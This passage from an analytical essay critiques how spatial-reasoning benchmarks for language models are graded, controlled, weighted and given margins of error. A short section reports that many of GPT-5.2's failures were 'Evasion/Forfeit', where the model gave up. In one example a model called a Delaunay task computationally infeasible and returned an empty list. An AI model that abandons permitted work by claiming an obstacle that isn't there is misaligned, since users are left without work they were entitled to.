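The second reply is the reference multiplied by 2. The prompt doesn't mention a reference polynomial, so it gives no basis for choosing one version over another. The coefficient rule can also pass a wrong answer. On a 128 × 128 grid with the reference 100.4 − x, the reply 101.4 − x has coefficients within 1% of the reference's but puts a column of 128 cells in the wrong region.

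The published scores suggest that the grader didn't use the coefficient rule, at least not as described. With nine pass/fail subtasks, a score has to be a multiple of one ninth, such as 22.2% or 66.7%. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 68.5% and GPT-5.2 50.0%, none of which is possible. (The same check works for Two Segments, where 88.9% is 24 out of 27.)

The cell rule fits better, but under it a constant function can always get at least half the cells right by matching the sign of the larger region. Sonnet's 26.2% is well below that, so either many of its replies failed before the grader evaluated them, or the grader does something that neither rule describes. The check for forbidden characters may be the cause, because its description doesn't list the decimal point as a permitted character. The reference in the table, 3.5 − x, might then fail while 7 − 2x passes.

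Vira and Harris have released their code, so running the four replies above through the grader would show which rule it applies. Curve fitting makes up only nine of the 285 subtasks, but it can change a close ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 57.6% overall, and GPT-5.2 would have led by about 0.6 points if curve fitting had been left out.

Another task is to find the largest prime number that a 3D printer can make as a stack of digits. To keep the answer finite, Vira and Harris forbid repeating any group of three digits between commas, but their list of checks forbids repeating any three consecutive digits. The best answer they know of begins 888,999,996. Its comma groups are all different, but it has five nines in a row, so the sequence 999 occurs three times. A grader that followed the list literally would reject this answer. Testing the grader on it would reveal the problem immediately.

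Mismatched subtask counts are less worrying than conflicting definitions, such as the two meanings of "flat" in Terrain Levelling, which can change a verdict. The description of the solid-joining task mentions 21 subtasks but the results list 22, and Hyper-Snake has 12 in one place and 13 in the other. Vira and Harris may simply have added a subtask after writing the description.

### Rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones

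A grader can reject a good answer, as the coefficient rule does with 7 − 2x, or accept a bad one, as it does with 101.4 − x. How much each error distorts the score depends on how good the model is. If a model's true success rate is s, the grader rejects a share r of the good answers, and it accepts a share a of the bad ones, the reported score is

s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. A model that solves 10% of the tasks scores 14%, and about a third of its passes are wrong answers. A model that solves 90% scores 86%, and about a third of its failures are correct answers. Accepting wrong answers is therefore the larger problem on a hard new test. Once models do well, rejecting correct answers becomes the larger problem, and the remaining failures may come more from the grader than from the models. Impossible tasks have a similar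 effect. If a tenth of the tasks have no solution, even a perfect model can't score above 90%.

Testers are more likely to notice when a grader rejects a good answer than when it accepts a wrong one, because people look into failures, especially when a strong model fails something easy, and few reread the answers that passed. Running the grader on known wrong answers helps, but it takes many of them to rule out a small error rate. Rejecting 100 out of 100 doesn't rule out a 3% error rate, because a grader that accepts 3% of wrong answers would still get that result about 5% of the time. The wrong answers should also resemble the mistakes that models make, such as a tower with one disk out of place, because even a poor grader will reject an empty list.

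## Finding out why a model passed or failed

Even on a sound test, a score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. A model that fails may have misread the input, lost track of the arrangement, made an arithmetic mistake or given up. One that passes may have worked out the layout or called a library function that returns the answer. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can run the same task twice, changing only one thing.

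### Seeing or reasoning

If a model fails with a picture but succeeds when the same scene comes as text, it probably had trouble reading the picture. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with tasks adapted from research on human and animal cognition. The text versions of its benchmark, SPACE, show each scene as a grid of characters. On the tasks about objects and small layouts, GPT-4o averaged 40.1% with pictures and 65.2% with text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 43.8% and 64.5%.

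These averages aren't directly comparable because one task has no text version and three others are much easier as text. The text version of mental rotation, for example, uses flat shapes instead of solid ones. The two versions of the other six tasks match closely, and averaging only those six makes the gap slightly wider for both models.

| Task | GPT-4o with pictures | GPT-4o with text | Random guessing |
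|---|---|---|---|
| Say where an object is from another object's position | 26.5% | 55.5% | 25% |
| Find the target symbols in a grid | 70.2% | 98.8% | 25% |
| Get through a maze | 10.4% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a sequence of taps on blocks | 68.0% | 82.5% | 25% |
| Add two grids of dots | 40.5% | 93.5% | 25% |
| Search boxes without repeating any | 40.0% | 76.7% | About 33% |
| Average | 42.6% | 71.4% | |

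On the dot grids, most of GPT-4o's difficulty seems to have come from reading the picture. But it did badly on both versions of the mazes, so reading the images better would not have been enough to solve them.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also checked that the models could read the inputs by asking simple questions about them. GPT-4o answered 92.4% of the questions about the perspective pictures correctly, yet scored close to chance on the perspective task. The researchers conclude that the models most likely lack spatial cognition. But the questions require less precision than the task. A model can correctly answer that a bat is left of a book without locating either one accurately enough to judge an angle.

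The check also showed that GPT-4o often misread the first-person videos of a walk that begin some tasks. It recognised the movement between two consecutive frames only 59.3% of the time, too rarely to reconstruct a route. The conclusion is better supported for the text maps, where GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the reading questions correctly but only 28.7% of those about directions between landmarks.

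These models date from 2024, and the gap between text and pictures has probably narrowed since. *TokenSwap* (2026) compares plain text with text that has pictures mixed in. It reports an average loss of about 10 percentage points for reasoning models, while the loss for other models often exceeds 15 points.

Testing a model on its own transcript of an image can show why it scores lower on images than on text. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) compares models' answers from the original text, an image of that text, and their own transcript of the image. Suppose a model scores 90% from the text, 75% from the image and 87% from the transcript. Misreading accounts for 3 points of the loss, and the other 12 are lost even though the model can read the image. The models in the study transcribed well but still reasoned worse from images. A diagram would be harder to transcribe than a page of text, so misreading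 might account for a different share of the loss on spatial tasks.

The reverse control gives the model's own description of a picture to a solver that reasons perfectly. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) uses both controls on a task where models learn a visual concept from a few examples. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.849 when given correct descriptions of the pictures, while the perfect solver scored 0.793 using Gemma's descriptions, so perception limited Gemma at least as much as reasoning did.

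With stronger models, the same approach can separate the difficulty of imagining a change from that of seeing it. *FlowBench* (2026) describes a change to a pictured scene and asks about the outcome, then asks again with a picture of the outcome. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower when it had to imagine the outcome. Claude Fable 5.1's was 5.0 points lower at low reasoning effort and 1.4 points lower at the highest. Astra's 3.1 points and Fable's 5.0 are about 30% of each model's errors, so most of the errors have some other cause. On simulated scenes, seeing the outcome lowered the proprietary models' accuracy, because their main difficulty there was judging distances in a picture.

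Pictures of a puzzle's intermediate steps don't always help models solve it. In *Unfolding Spatial Cognition* (Li, Bigverdi and colleagues, 2026), people solved puzzles 7.5 seconds faster on average when they saw these steps. Most models also scored higher, but GPT-4o and o1 got worse at tangrams, where flat pieces have to fit together into a shape.

### What a text version gives away

Describing a scene in text removes the need for vision, but it may also give the model exact numbers that a person looking at the scene wouldn't have. If a car is at (2, 5) in one description and at (2, 9) in the next, the model can subtract to find that it moved 4 units along one axis.

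SiT-Bench consists of 3,892 text-only questions about streets, rooms, games and robots, with many distances and angles stated. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, report that Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the models tested, at 59.5%, compared with 74.4% for people and 27.3% for guessing. Gemini scored 92.8% on questions about how the viewer or an object had moved, above the human baseline of 83.0%, but only 45% on mental rotation, where people scored 68%.

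The effect of reasoning also varied by type of question. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned before answering, its score rose from 60.6% to 85.8% on the motion questions but fell from 29.5% to 13.3% on questions about hands and objects. The rise is consistent with the motion questions being largely calculation, but reasoning may also have helped the model follow the descriptions.

Models also make calculation errors. In one task, the model has to count the objects in a room from several overlapping views. Guo and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes correctly identified which objects appeared twice but still got the total wrong. A grader that checks only the total can't distinguish this error from a failure to match the views.

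The lowest scores came from cognitive mapping, where the model turns a description into a structured map. Gemini scored highest among the models at 8.3%, and people scored only 26.8%. The low human score suggests that the grading is strict or that the descriptions are too vague. Two models scored zero when they reasoned before answering, which looks more like a formatting problem than a loss of mapping ability.

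Guo and colleagues also compared language models with versions trained on images, testing both on text alone. Qwen3-8B scored 37.9% and the image-trained version 42.1%, and they take this as a sign that training on images improves a model's grasp of space. But when both models reasoned before answering, they scored 45.0% and 45.7%, which shrank the gap from 4.2 points to 0.7. The two models' training may also differ in more than the images.

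The descriptions in Jiang and colleagues' SpatialText benchmark are less exact. People wrote them from photographs of rooms, using compass directions, the viewpoint of a person or object in the room, or a mixture. DeepSeek-V3.2, by far the largest model tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly when the descriptions used compass directions and 58.7% when they used viewpoints. Most of the other models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

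Jiang and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that changes of perspective are a key bottleneck. None of the 46 questions in their viewpoint group requires a change of perspective. Across the other two groups, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 86.3% of the questions that do require one, compared with 74.6% of questions about where things are. Three of the seven smaller models also did better on the change-of-perspective questions.

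One example from Jiang and colleagues is still a good basis for a test. Someone lies on their back with their head to the north, and the question is which compass direction is to their left. The correct answer is east, but models tend to answer west. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how often "left" and "west" occur together in text. However, a model would also answer west if it treated the person as standing and facing north.

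Changing one detail can help separate these explanations. If the person lies face down instead, left becomes west. A model that relies on the association would answer west both times, and so would one that ignores posture. If the person's head also points south, the correct answer becomes east. A model that ignores posture would answer east too, because left is east for someone standing and facing south, but a model that relies on a fixed association would still answer west. Replacing familiar names, as the obfuscated planning tasks do, also makes associations less useful.

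A scene that is easy to understand at a glance can be hard to keep in mind when it is described in text. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked questions about household scenes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89% of simple factual questions correctly, but only about a quarter of those about viewpoints. In a pilot, people scored 0% on hard viewpoint questions in every language. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the load that text places on working memory, though an unclear convention or a strict answer format might also explain a score of exactly zero in all eight languages. Under either explanation, failing these questions would be weak evidence of a deficit specific to language models.

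### One maze in two formats

A text version can itself take several forms. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave models the same mazes as a list of connections and as a grid of characters. A small example, with coordinates given as column and row, looks like this:

```
List:  (0,0)-(1,0)  (1,0)-(1,1)  (1,1)-(1,2)  (1,2)-(2,2)

Grid:  S . #
       # . #
       # . E
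```

To move from (1,1), a model given the list has to find another pair that contains (1,1). If it is given the grid instead, it has to find the character directly below, several characters later in the text, and then work out that character's coordinates.

Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 mazes of each size, with the start and goal in opposite corners. The model either answered directly or followed an instruction to work step by step.

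| Maze | Prompt | List | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | Answer directly | 8% | 34% |
| 5 × 5 | Step by step | 86% | 34% |
| 7 × 7 | Answer directly | 6% | 16% |
| 7 × 7 | Step by step | 80% | 16% |
| 9 × 9 | Answer directly | 2% | 10% |
| 9 × 9 | Step by step | 42% | 14% |

Gemini's drop from 86% to 34% between the two input formats is far too large to be luck with 50 mazes. Li and colleagues conclude that models use methods tied to a particular format and don't build a robust internal map. If Gemini turned both inputs into the same map and then planned on it, the two scores should be similar. So at least one of those steps must depend on the format, but the scores don't show which.

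Alternatively, the grid may be hard to parse. A model might be able to use a map but unable to construct one from rows of characters. A tester could check this by asking the model to convert the grid into a list, grading the list with a program, and having the model solve the maze from its own list. If the lists are wrong, parsing is causing the failure.

Success with the list isn't evidence of a map either. The same list could record who knows whom, and the task would then be to find a chain of acquaintances. When Gemini explained its answers to questions about distances in these mazes, it wrote out a standard search through the connections, one step at a time. The instruction to work step by step probably prompts this kind of search, which would explain why it raised the list score by 78 points and didn't change the grid score. The instruction also put the list ahead of the grid, which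 had scored higher when Gemini answered directly.

The grid scores are so similar that something in the test may be capping them. With step-by-step prompts, the four models in the study scored between 26% and 34% on 5 × 5 grids, although their list scores ranged from 30% to 86%. The grader requires an exact match with a stored route, but the mazes contain loops and may have several equally short routes, so it could mark a correct route wrong. Coordinates may also cause errors, because the walls run between cells and a character grid needs extra rows and columns to draw them. A model that counts characters could therefore give the right route with the wrong numbers. In the sample grid printed in the paper, walls block both squares next to the exit, but that grid may be only an illustration, since Li and colleagues say that every test maze has a solution. Sending a known correct route for each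 grid through the grader would show whether there is a cap.

A better test of a stable map is to ask the same question twice. Li and colleagues asked four questions about distances in each maze, with the last identical to the first. On 5 × 5 mazes, DeepSeek-Chat answered correctly 50% of the time on the first question and 84% when it was repeated. Its answer must have changed for at least 17 of the 50 mazes, and a difference in format can't explain the change. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50% both times, which is no better than guessing, so its equal scores are little evidence of a stable map.

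### More room to reason

A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens. To see how much reasoning matters, Vira and Harris limited the number of tokens GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could generate on the 75 axiomatic subtasks of the Spatial Competence Benchmark. The prompt stated the limit, which covered both the reasoning and the answer. GPT-5.2's score rose from 4% with 1,024 tokens to 76% with 32,768, then fell to 73% with 65,536. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 12% to 55% and stayed there.

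Unfinished replies partly explain the low scores at the start. A model that uses its whole token limit on reasoning returns no answer and scores zero, however good its reasoning was. Sonnet 4.5 was particularly at risk because its settings let reasoning use all but one token of the limit. Counting the replies that hit the limit would show how many failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones.

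The dip at the end is two subtasks, from 57 right to 55. With one attempt at each, it could easily be luck. There were 56 right in the main test, which didn't vary the limit.

Raising the token limit above about 32,768 did not improve these two models' results on these tasks. The models did use more tokens when they could, so the plateau isn't simply due to unused tokens. Vira and Harris say that the plateau confirms "saturation in spatial reasoning capacity", which is a broader claim than the data support.

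The sweep doesn't show that the limit is spatial, though, because accuracy might level off in the same way on timetables or logic puzzles. A tester would have to run those too. Of GPT-5.2's 19 failed subtasks in the main test, seven come from Topology Enumeration, on which Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right, and six come from Classify Behaviour. A misunderstood instruction or convention could produce such clusters, and more tokens wouldn't necessarily fix that.

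A plateau can also be specific to one model rather than a lasting limit of language models. In Snorkel AI's text-only test *SnorkelSpatial*, a model reads a description of pieces on a board and a list of 10 to 200 moves and turns, then answers where a piece has ended up or which way it faces. GPT-5 scored 74%, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 99%.

Telling a model to reason step by step is a cruder way to vary effort, and it can lower scores. On the viewpoint questions by Pan and colleagues, this instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 percentage points but lowered the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. Similarly, according to Epoch AI's *spatialviz bench* page, step-by-step prompts help most closed models on visual puzzles but hurt many open ones. A longer answer may give a weak model more chances to make a mistake. Using the same prompt for every model therefore favours some models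 over others.

### With and without code

Comparing scores with and without tools shows how much of a failure comes from calculation. Vira and Harris ran every task twice, once with only the prompt and once with a Python interpreter and web search. Each arrow in the table points from the score without tools to the score with them.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
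| Delaunay triangulation | 8% → 64% | 4% → 40% | 16% → 64% |
| Tetrahedra shadow | 16% → 9% | 31% → 52% | 5% → 73% |
| Cutting a grid into rectangles | 17% → 50% | 33% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Box packing | 69% → 53% | 96% → 75% | 33% → 44% |
| Topology Enumeration | 40% → 60% | 100% → 50% | 30% → 30% |
| All 22 tasks | 34.9% → 38.1% | 57.6% → 66.4% | 57.6% → 64.4% |

Scores on Delaunay triangulation rose by 36 to 56 percentage points because standard libraries contain a function for it, and a model that calls the function doesn't need to reason about circles and triangles. The scores still stopped at 64%, possibly because models didn't use the function, copied its output incorrectly or left long lists unfinished. Such failures are weak evidence about spatial reasoning.

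On the axiomatic tasks, tools lowered Gemini's score by 6.7 points and GPT-5.2's by 4.0. Gemini's entire loss comes from five subtasks of Topology Enumeration, and GPT-5.2's comes from one subtask in each of three tasks. Vira and Harris suggest that using tools can displace effective reasoning, but Gemini may have written a faulty program or followed a different convention for the labels, and GPT-5.2's loss is small enough to be due to chance.

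The score without tools shows whether a model can keep track of an arrangement by itself. For an engineer who needs a correct mesh and doesn't care how the model produces it, the score with tools is the relevant one. Neither score isolates arithmetic. To do that, a tester could provide a calculator without geometry libraries or web search. If a model that failed without tools then succeeds, it had the right method but was making arithmetic mistakes.

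### Sorting the mistakes

Vira and Harris also sorted the failures by type. They gave each attempt that scored below 0.6 to GPT-5.2-chat, along with the prompt, the verifier's output and the model's reasoning where it was available. GPT-5.2-chat had to choose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evasion/Forfeit | The model declines the task or returns an empty or placeholder answer |
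| Trivialized/Misframed | It solves an easier or different problem |
| Runaway Overthinking | It reasons at length without producing a usable answer |
| Local-Only | The parts make sense but don't fit together |
| Near-Miss | The answer is mostly right and fails a single check |

Local-Only was the most common label for Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5, and made up 68% of Sonnet's failures without tools. In a typical example from Two Segments, the model placed both segments correctly on the boundary of the square and reasoned sensibly about the number of pieces, but one piece was a quadrilateral where the prompt asked for a pentagon.

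Evasion/Forfeit accounted for 68% of GPT-5.2's failures. In one Delaunay task, a model declared the problem computationally infeasible and returned an empty list. Giving up that often could lower a score substantially without showing what the model could have done. With tools, the share of failures that were evasions fell to 44% for GPT-5.2 but tripled for Sonnet.

GPT-5.2-chat belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, so it might label that model's answers more leniently or make the same mistakes. The results don't show obvious favouritism, since evasion is an unflattering label. Still, a tester should have people label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and repeat the labelling with a model from another company. The labels for Gemini's answers rest on less evidence than the others because Gemini doesn't show its reasoning.

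The labeling instructions are a bigger problem. For Delaunay triangulation, they count a reply with many missing or extra triangles as Local-Only. A list of random triangles would also fit that description, so in this task the label often reflects the number of wrong triangles rather than whether the model's local reasoning was sound.

A correct Local-Only label also doesn't prove that the model has particular difficulty with the whole. Occasional mistakes in individual parts can produce the same kind of answer, as they do in long Tower of Hanoi solutions. A model that gets each part right 95% of the time will get a 30-part answer completely right only 21% of the time.

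A verifier can distinguish errors in individual triangles from errors in combining them, without a judge. It first checks whether any other point lies inside the circle through each triangle's corners, then whether the triangles that pass overlap or leave gaps. If most replies contain triangles that fail the first check, the model needs to get better at the individual steps. If nearly every triangle passes but the set still leaves a gap, the model has difficulty combining them.

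### Looking inside the model

Researchers who can access a model's internal activity can look there for a representation of the spatial arrangement. An and colleagues trained probes, the linear formulas described earlier, to recover positions from the activity of small models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the last ones, where the model produces its answer.

A readable signal need not be one that the model uses. Imagine a walker who goes 3 steps east, 2 north and 1 east. If the model's activity merely records these numbers and directions, a probe can learn to add them up and report the position (4, 2). The probe has then done the sum, and the model may never have done it. The scores from An and colleagues for tracking a location in English show how far a readable signal and a right answer can come apart:

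| Model | How well the probe recovered the location (R²) | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 0.17 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 0.40 | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 0.39 | 2.0% |

The location was about as easy to read from Llama as from the instruction-trained version of Qwen, yet Llama answered only 2% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score well above that on a multiple-choice test, so Llama probably failed to answer in the required form. The location was much harder to read from the base version of Qwen, which still scored nearly as well as the instruction-trained version.

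To find out whether a signal affects the model's answer, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. An and colleagues copied activity from a run with a different position into the current run. The model's output shifted towards the other position, most strongly when they changed layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all when they changed the last layers. This is much better evidence that the model uses the position in its answer than a probe can provide.

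The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks Qwen's internal activity into simpler components called features, and switched off the features most closely tied to space. Accuracy fell by 14.5% on tracking a location and by 29% on tracking the direction someone faces. Switching off unrelated features made almost no difference. The 29% must be a relative drop, because Qwen got at most 28% of the direction questions right to begin with. On 200 questions, that would be a fall from about 56 correct answers to 40, and Qwen was already close to guessing. The location result is more convincing because Qwen was better at that task to begin with.

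The important features overlapped by only 12% to 18% between tasks, which is further evidence of several partial skills. But these models had to answer without writing out their steps. A model that writes out its steps can record the current position in the text and refer back to it, so it may matter much less if its internal map fades before the last layer.

Negative results also need careful interpretation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* describes pushing a model's activity along the direction that separates image input from text input. In the larger of two models, this had no effect on spatial answers at first, and the researchers concluded that the model handled space separately from vision. They had estimated the direction from random image tokens instead of images. When they estimated it again from images passed through the model's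 normal input process, the new direction differed from the old one by 56 to 65 degrees, and pushing along it did change the answers.

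## Reading an overall score

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both score 57.6% on the Spatial Competence Benchmark without tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 34.9%. Despite the tie, the two leaders' scores on a given task differ by 22 percentage points on average. For example, Gemini is far ahead on Topology Enumeration, and GPT-5.2 is far ahead on cutting grids into rectangles. Gemini does better on eight of the 22 tasks, GPT-5.2 does better on ten, and they tie on four.

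### Three ways to average

Vira and Harris also publish a score for each of their three groups of tasks:

| Group | Tasks | Subtasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | 5 | 75 | 49.3% | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| Constructive | 13 | 171 | 30.2% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| Planning | 4 | 39 | 27.5% | 39.0% | 50.0% |

Their overall score counts every subtask equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size:

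Gemini 3 Pro: (75 × 81.3 + 171 × 51.4 + 39 × 39.0) / 285 = 57.6

GPT-5.2: (75 × 74.7 + 171 × 51.9 + 39 × 50.0) / 285 = 57.6

Gemini leads by the equivalent of 5.0 subtasks on the axiomatic tasks, and GPT-5.2 leads by a combined 5.1 in the other two groups. The overall scores tie because these leads nearly cancel out, which they would not do if each group or each task counted equally instead.

| What counts equally | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro with tools | GPT-5.2 with tools |
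|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks | 57.6 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 64.4 |
| Groups | 57.2 | 58.9 | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| Tasks | 51.9 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 54.3 |

Without tools, the leader depends on the method. With tools, Gemini leads every time, but by anything from 2 to 8 points.

Each method weights some tasks oddly. When subtasks count equally, a task's weight depends on how many instances the builders happened to include. The pipe-laying task supplies 40 of the 285 subtasks, one more than the whole planning group. Without that task, Gemini would lead by 53.1 to 52.3. When groups count equally, one planning subtask counts as much as 4.4 constructive ones. When tasks count equally, the single question about the largest printable prime counts as much as all 40 pipe-laying subtasks. All three models scored zero on that question, so it lowers every average without changing the order.

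The right weights depend on what the score is for. A warehouse that wants a model to pack boxes should look at the packing task, where Gemini did far better than GPT-5.2, rather than the overall score, where the two tied.

### How much could be luck

If a model passes a share p of n independent pass/fail items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 57.6% on 285 subtasks has a margin of error of about ±6 points. For the 39 planning subtasks, the margin is ±15 or ±16. The margin on the difference between two models is wider, roughly ±8 points overall and ±22 for planning. GPT-5.2's 11-point lead on planning amounts to about four subtasks and could easily be due to chance.

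The formula is for pass/fail items, but half of the 22 tasks give partial credit. A model that passes half the items and a model that scores 0.5 on every item both average 50%, but the second model's scores don't vary. Partial credit therefore makes the true margin narrower than the one the formula gives.

The assumption of independence matters more, and it errs in the other direction. A model that thinks of spacing pipe ends around a circle can solve many of the pipe loops, and one that doesn't will probably fail many of them. If the results for m similar items have a correlation of r with each other, they carry about as much information as

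m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

unrelated items. With 40 loops and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the overall score's margin of error, treating tasks rather than subtasks as independent. For each task, you subtract the overall score from the task's score and multiply by its number of subtasks. You then square the 22 results, add them up, take the square root and divide by 285. Multiplying by 1.96, with a small correction for having only 22 tasks, gives about ±17 points for Gemini and ±18 for GPT-5.2. By this estimate, the 285 subtasks give about as much precision as 30 unrelated ones would. Even these margins may be too narrow, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that such estimates are too small when there are few clusters of related items.

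These wide margins apply to predicting how a model would do on a new set of similar spatial tasks. The margin on the difference between Gemini's and GPT-5.2's scores is smaller, about ±10 points, because both models do badly on some of the same tasks, such as Delaunay triangulation and Terrain Levelling.

Someone who cares only about these 285 subtasks needs to know instead how much the score would change if the model took the same test again. Vira and Harris ran each model once per subtask, so their results don't show this. GPT-5.2 might pass the same subtasks every time, in which case its score would never change. Or it might have a 57.6% chance of passing each one, in which case its score would vary by about ±6 points from run to run. Running the test three times would start to distinguish between these possibilities.

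The formula can fail completely when a test has few items. GPT-5.2 got full marks on all eleven Fluid Simulation targets, so p is 1 and the margin is zero, as if the model could never fail. But a model with a 76% chance of passing each target would also pass all eleven about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard margins like this one are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends other methods.

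Many benchmark papers don't report a margin of error. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Whether the groups get harder

All three models did best on the axiomatic tasks, worse on the constructive ones and worst on planning. Vira and Harris take this as a sign of "a genuine difficulty gradient". The order is the same when the models use tools, and when the tasks within each group count equally.

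GPT-5.2, however, scored 51.9% on the constructive tasks and 50.0% on the planning tasks, where each subtask is worth 2.6 points, so one more planning success would have reversed the order. Its scores on the four planning tasks were 100% for Fluid Simulation, 57.7% for Hyper-Snake, 16.7% for a 3D maze and 0% for Terrain Levelling. The 50% average is close only to the Hyper-Snake score.

The group average also depends heavily on which tasks it includes. Without Terrain Levelling, whose zeros may be due to a confusing definition or an unreachable target, the planning scores would be 65.0% for GPT-5.2, 50.7% for Gemini and 35.8% for Sonnet. Planning would then be easier than construction for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet and about equally hard for Gemini. Leaving out the pipe task instead would lower GPT-5.2's constructive score to 40.2%, well below its planning score.

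The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks. Three groups of tasks can be ranked in only six orders, so the expected order would appear by chance one time in six. The models also took the same tasks and find some of the same ones hard, so the three matching orders are not independent evidence.

The designers also chose how hard to make each instance. Using only two-dimensional grids in the Hyper-Snake task would have raised the planning scores, since models solved those nearly perfectly. The gap between the axiomatic tasks and the rest is larger (19 to 30 points between the axiomatic and constructive groups) and more likely to remain under different choices. But it may still reflect the instance sizes the designers chose as much as any difference between inferring a structure and building one.

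### Averages across several benchmarks

The same problems appear when researchers combine whole benchmarks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCLI*, trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to use software that locates objects and measures depth and orientation. They compared these models with general ones on five benchmarks, two of which have two parts. The general models' results without the software were:

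| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialCLI-Bench | 48.8 | 52.9 | 43.8 |
| MindCube | 70.3 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| MMSI, camera motion | 52.7 | 59.5 | 43.2 |
| MMSI, camera positions | 62.4 | 51.6 | 45.2 |
| DA-2K | 79.2 | 67.7 | 76.3 |
| BOPASK, trajectories | 51.5 | 48.6 | 61.3 |
| BOPASK, rearranging objects | 56.4 | 14.2 | 42.4 |
| Average of the seven results | 60.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
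| Average of the five benchmarks | 62.0 | 56.4 | 55.8 |

Zhou and colleagues use the last row, which they calculate by averaging the parts of each two-part benchmark before combining it with the others. This puts Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus, while a direct average of the seven results puts it behind. The main reason is Gemini's score of 14.2 on rearranging objects, which counts for a seventh of the direct average and a tenth of theirs.

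The scores in the table use different units. SpatialCLI-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions with six options, so its score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would get about 17%. In BOPASK, the model marks points on an image, and its score falls from 100 to zero as their average distance from the reference points grows from zero to 15% of the image's width. A reply that is off by 7.5% scores 50, but would score 75 if the limit were 30%. Changing that limit would therefore change the overall average even if the models stayed the same.

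An average can also hide where an improvement comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 62.0 to 68.1 with the added software. About four fifths of the gain came from SpatialCLI-Bench, which Zhou and colleagues built to require combinations of exactly these measurements. The score for rearranging objects fell by 6.9 points.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such comparisons fairer in the EASI study, *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*. They ran models on eight spatial benchmarks with the same instructions and rules for extracting answers. They also corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing, so that a random guesser gets 0 on every benchmark.

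GPT-5 had the highest average, 43.1, and led on every benchmark except MindCube. Its scores ranged from 20.1 on MMSI to 78.5 on CoreCognition, so the average is a poor measure of how close it is to full spatial ability. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them, but the study still shows how much the method affects a score.

On MindCube, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Grok-4 by 39.5 to 38.1 with the standard prompt, but Grok-4 led by 63.6% to 57.6% with the benchmark's own prompt and scoring. On SpatialViz, Grok-4 scored −6.6, which is worse than guessing. It often reasoned past the limit of 16,384 tokens, and the graders counted those unfinished replies as wrong. The SpatialViz result widened Grok-4's gap to the model ranked above it, ByteDance's Seed 1.6, from 0.2 points to 2.7.

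An overall score that weights benchmarks equally doesn't weight the abilities they test equally. In Cai and colleagues' classification, seven of the eight benchmarks test perspective-taking, but only two test folding, deforming or assembling objects. A model that is good at imagining other viewpoints therefore gets credit for it repeatedly.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of repetition, using the scores of 51 models on twelve benchmarks for spatial and physical understanding. In two pairs of benchmarks, both benchmarks ranked the models in almost the same order. One pair tests pointing at places in an image, and the other tests basic relations such as position and depth. Merging each pair into a single result moved 22 of the 51 models by three or more places in the overall ranking. GPT-4o, which is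 weak at pointing, rose nine places, and Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied-7B dropped nine.

### Whether spatial tests agree

Even with better weights and narrower margins, a score may not measure spatial ability. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure is called construct validity. A tester can look for evidence of it by checking whether different spatial tests agree with each other (convergent validity), whether they agree more with each other than with verbal or mathematical tests (discriminant validity), and whether they predict performance outside the test (predictive validity).

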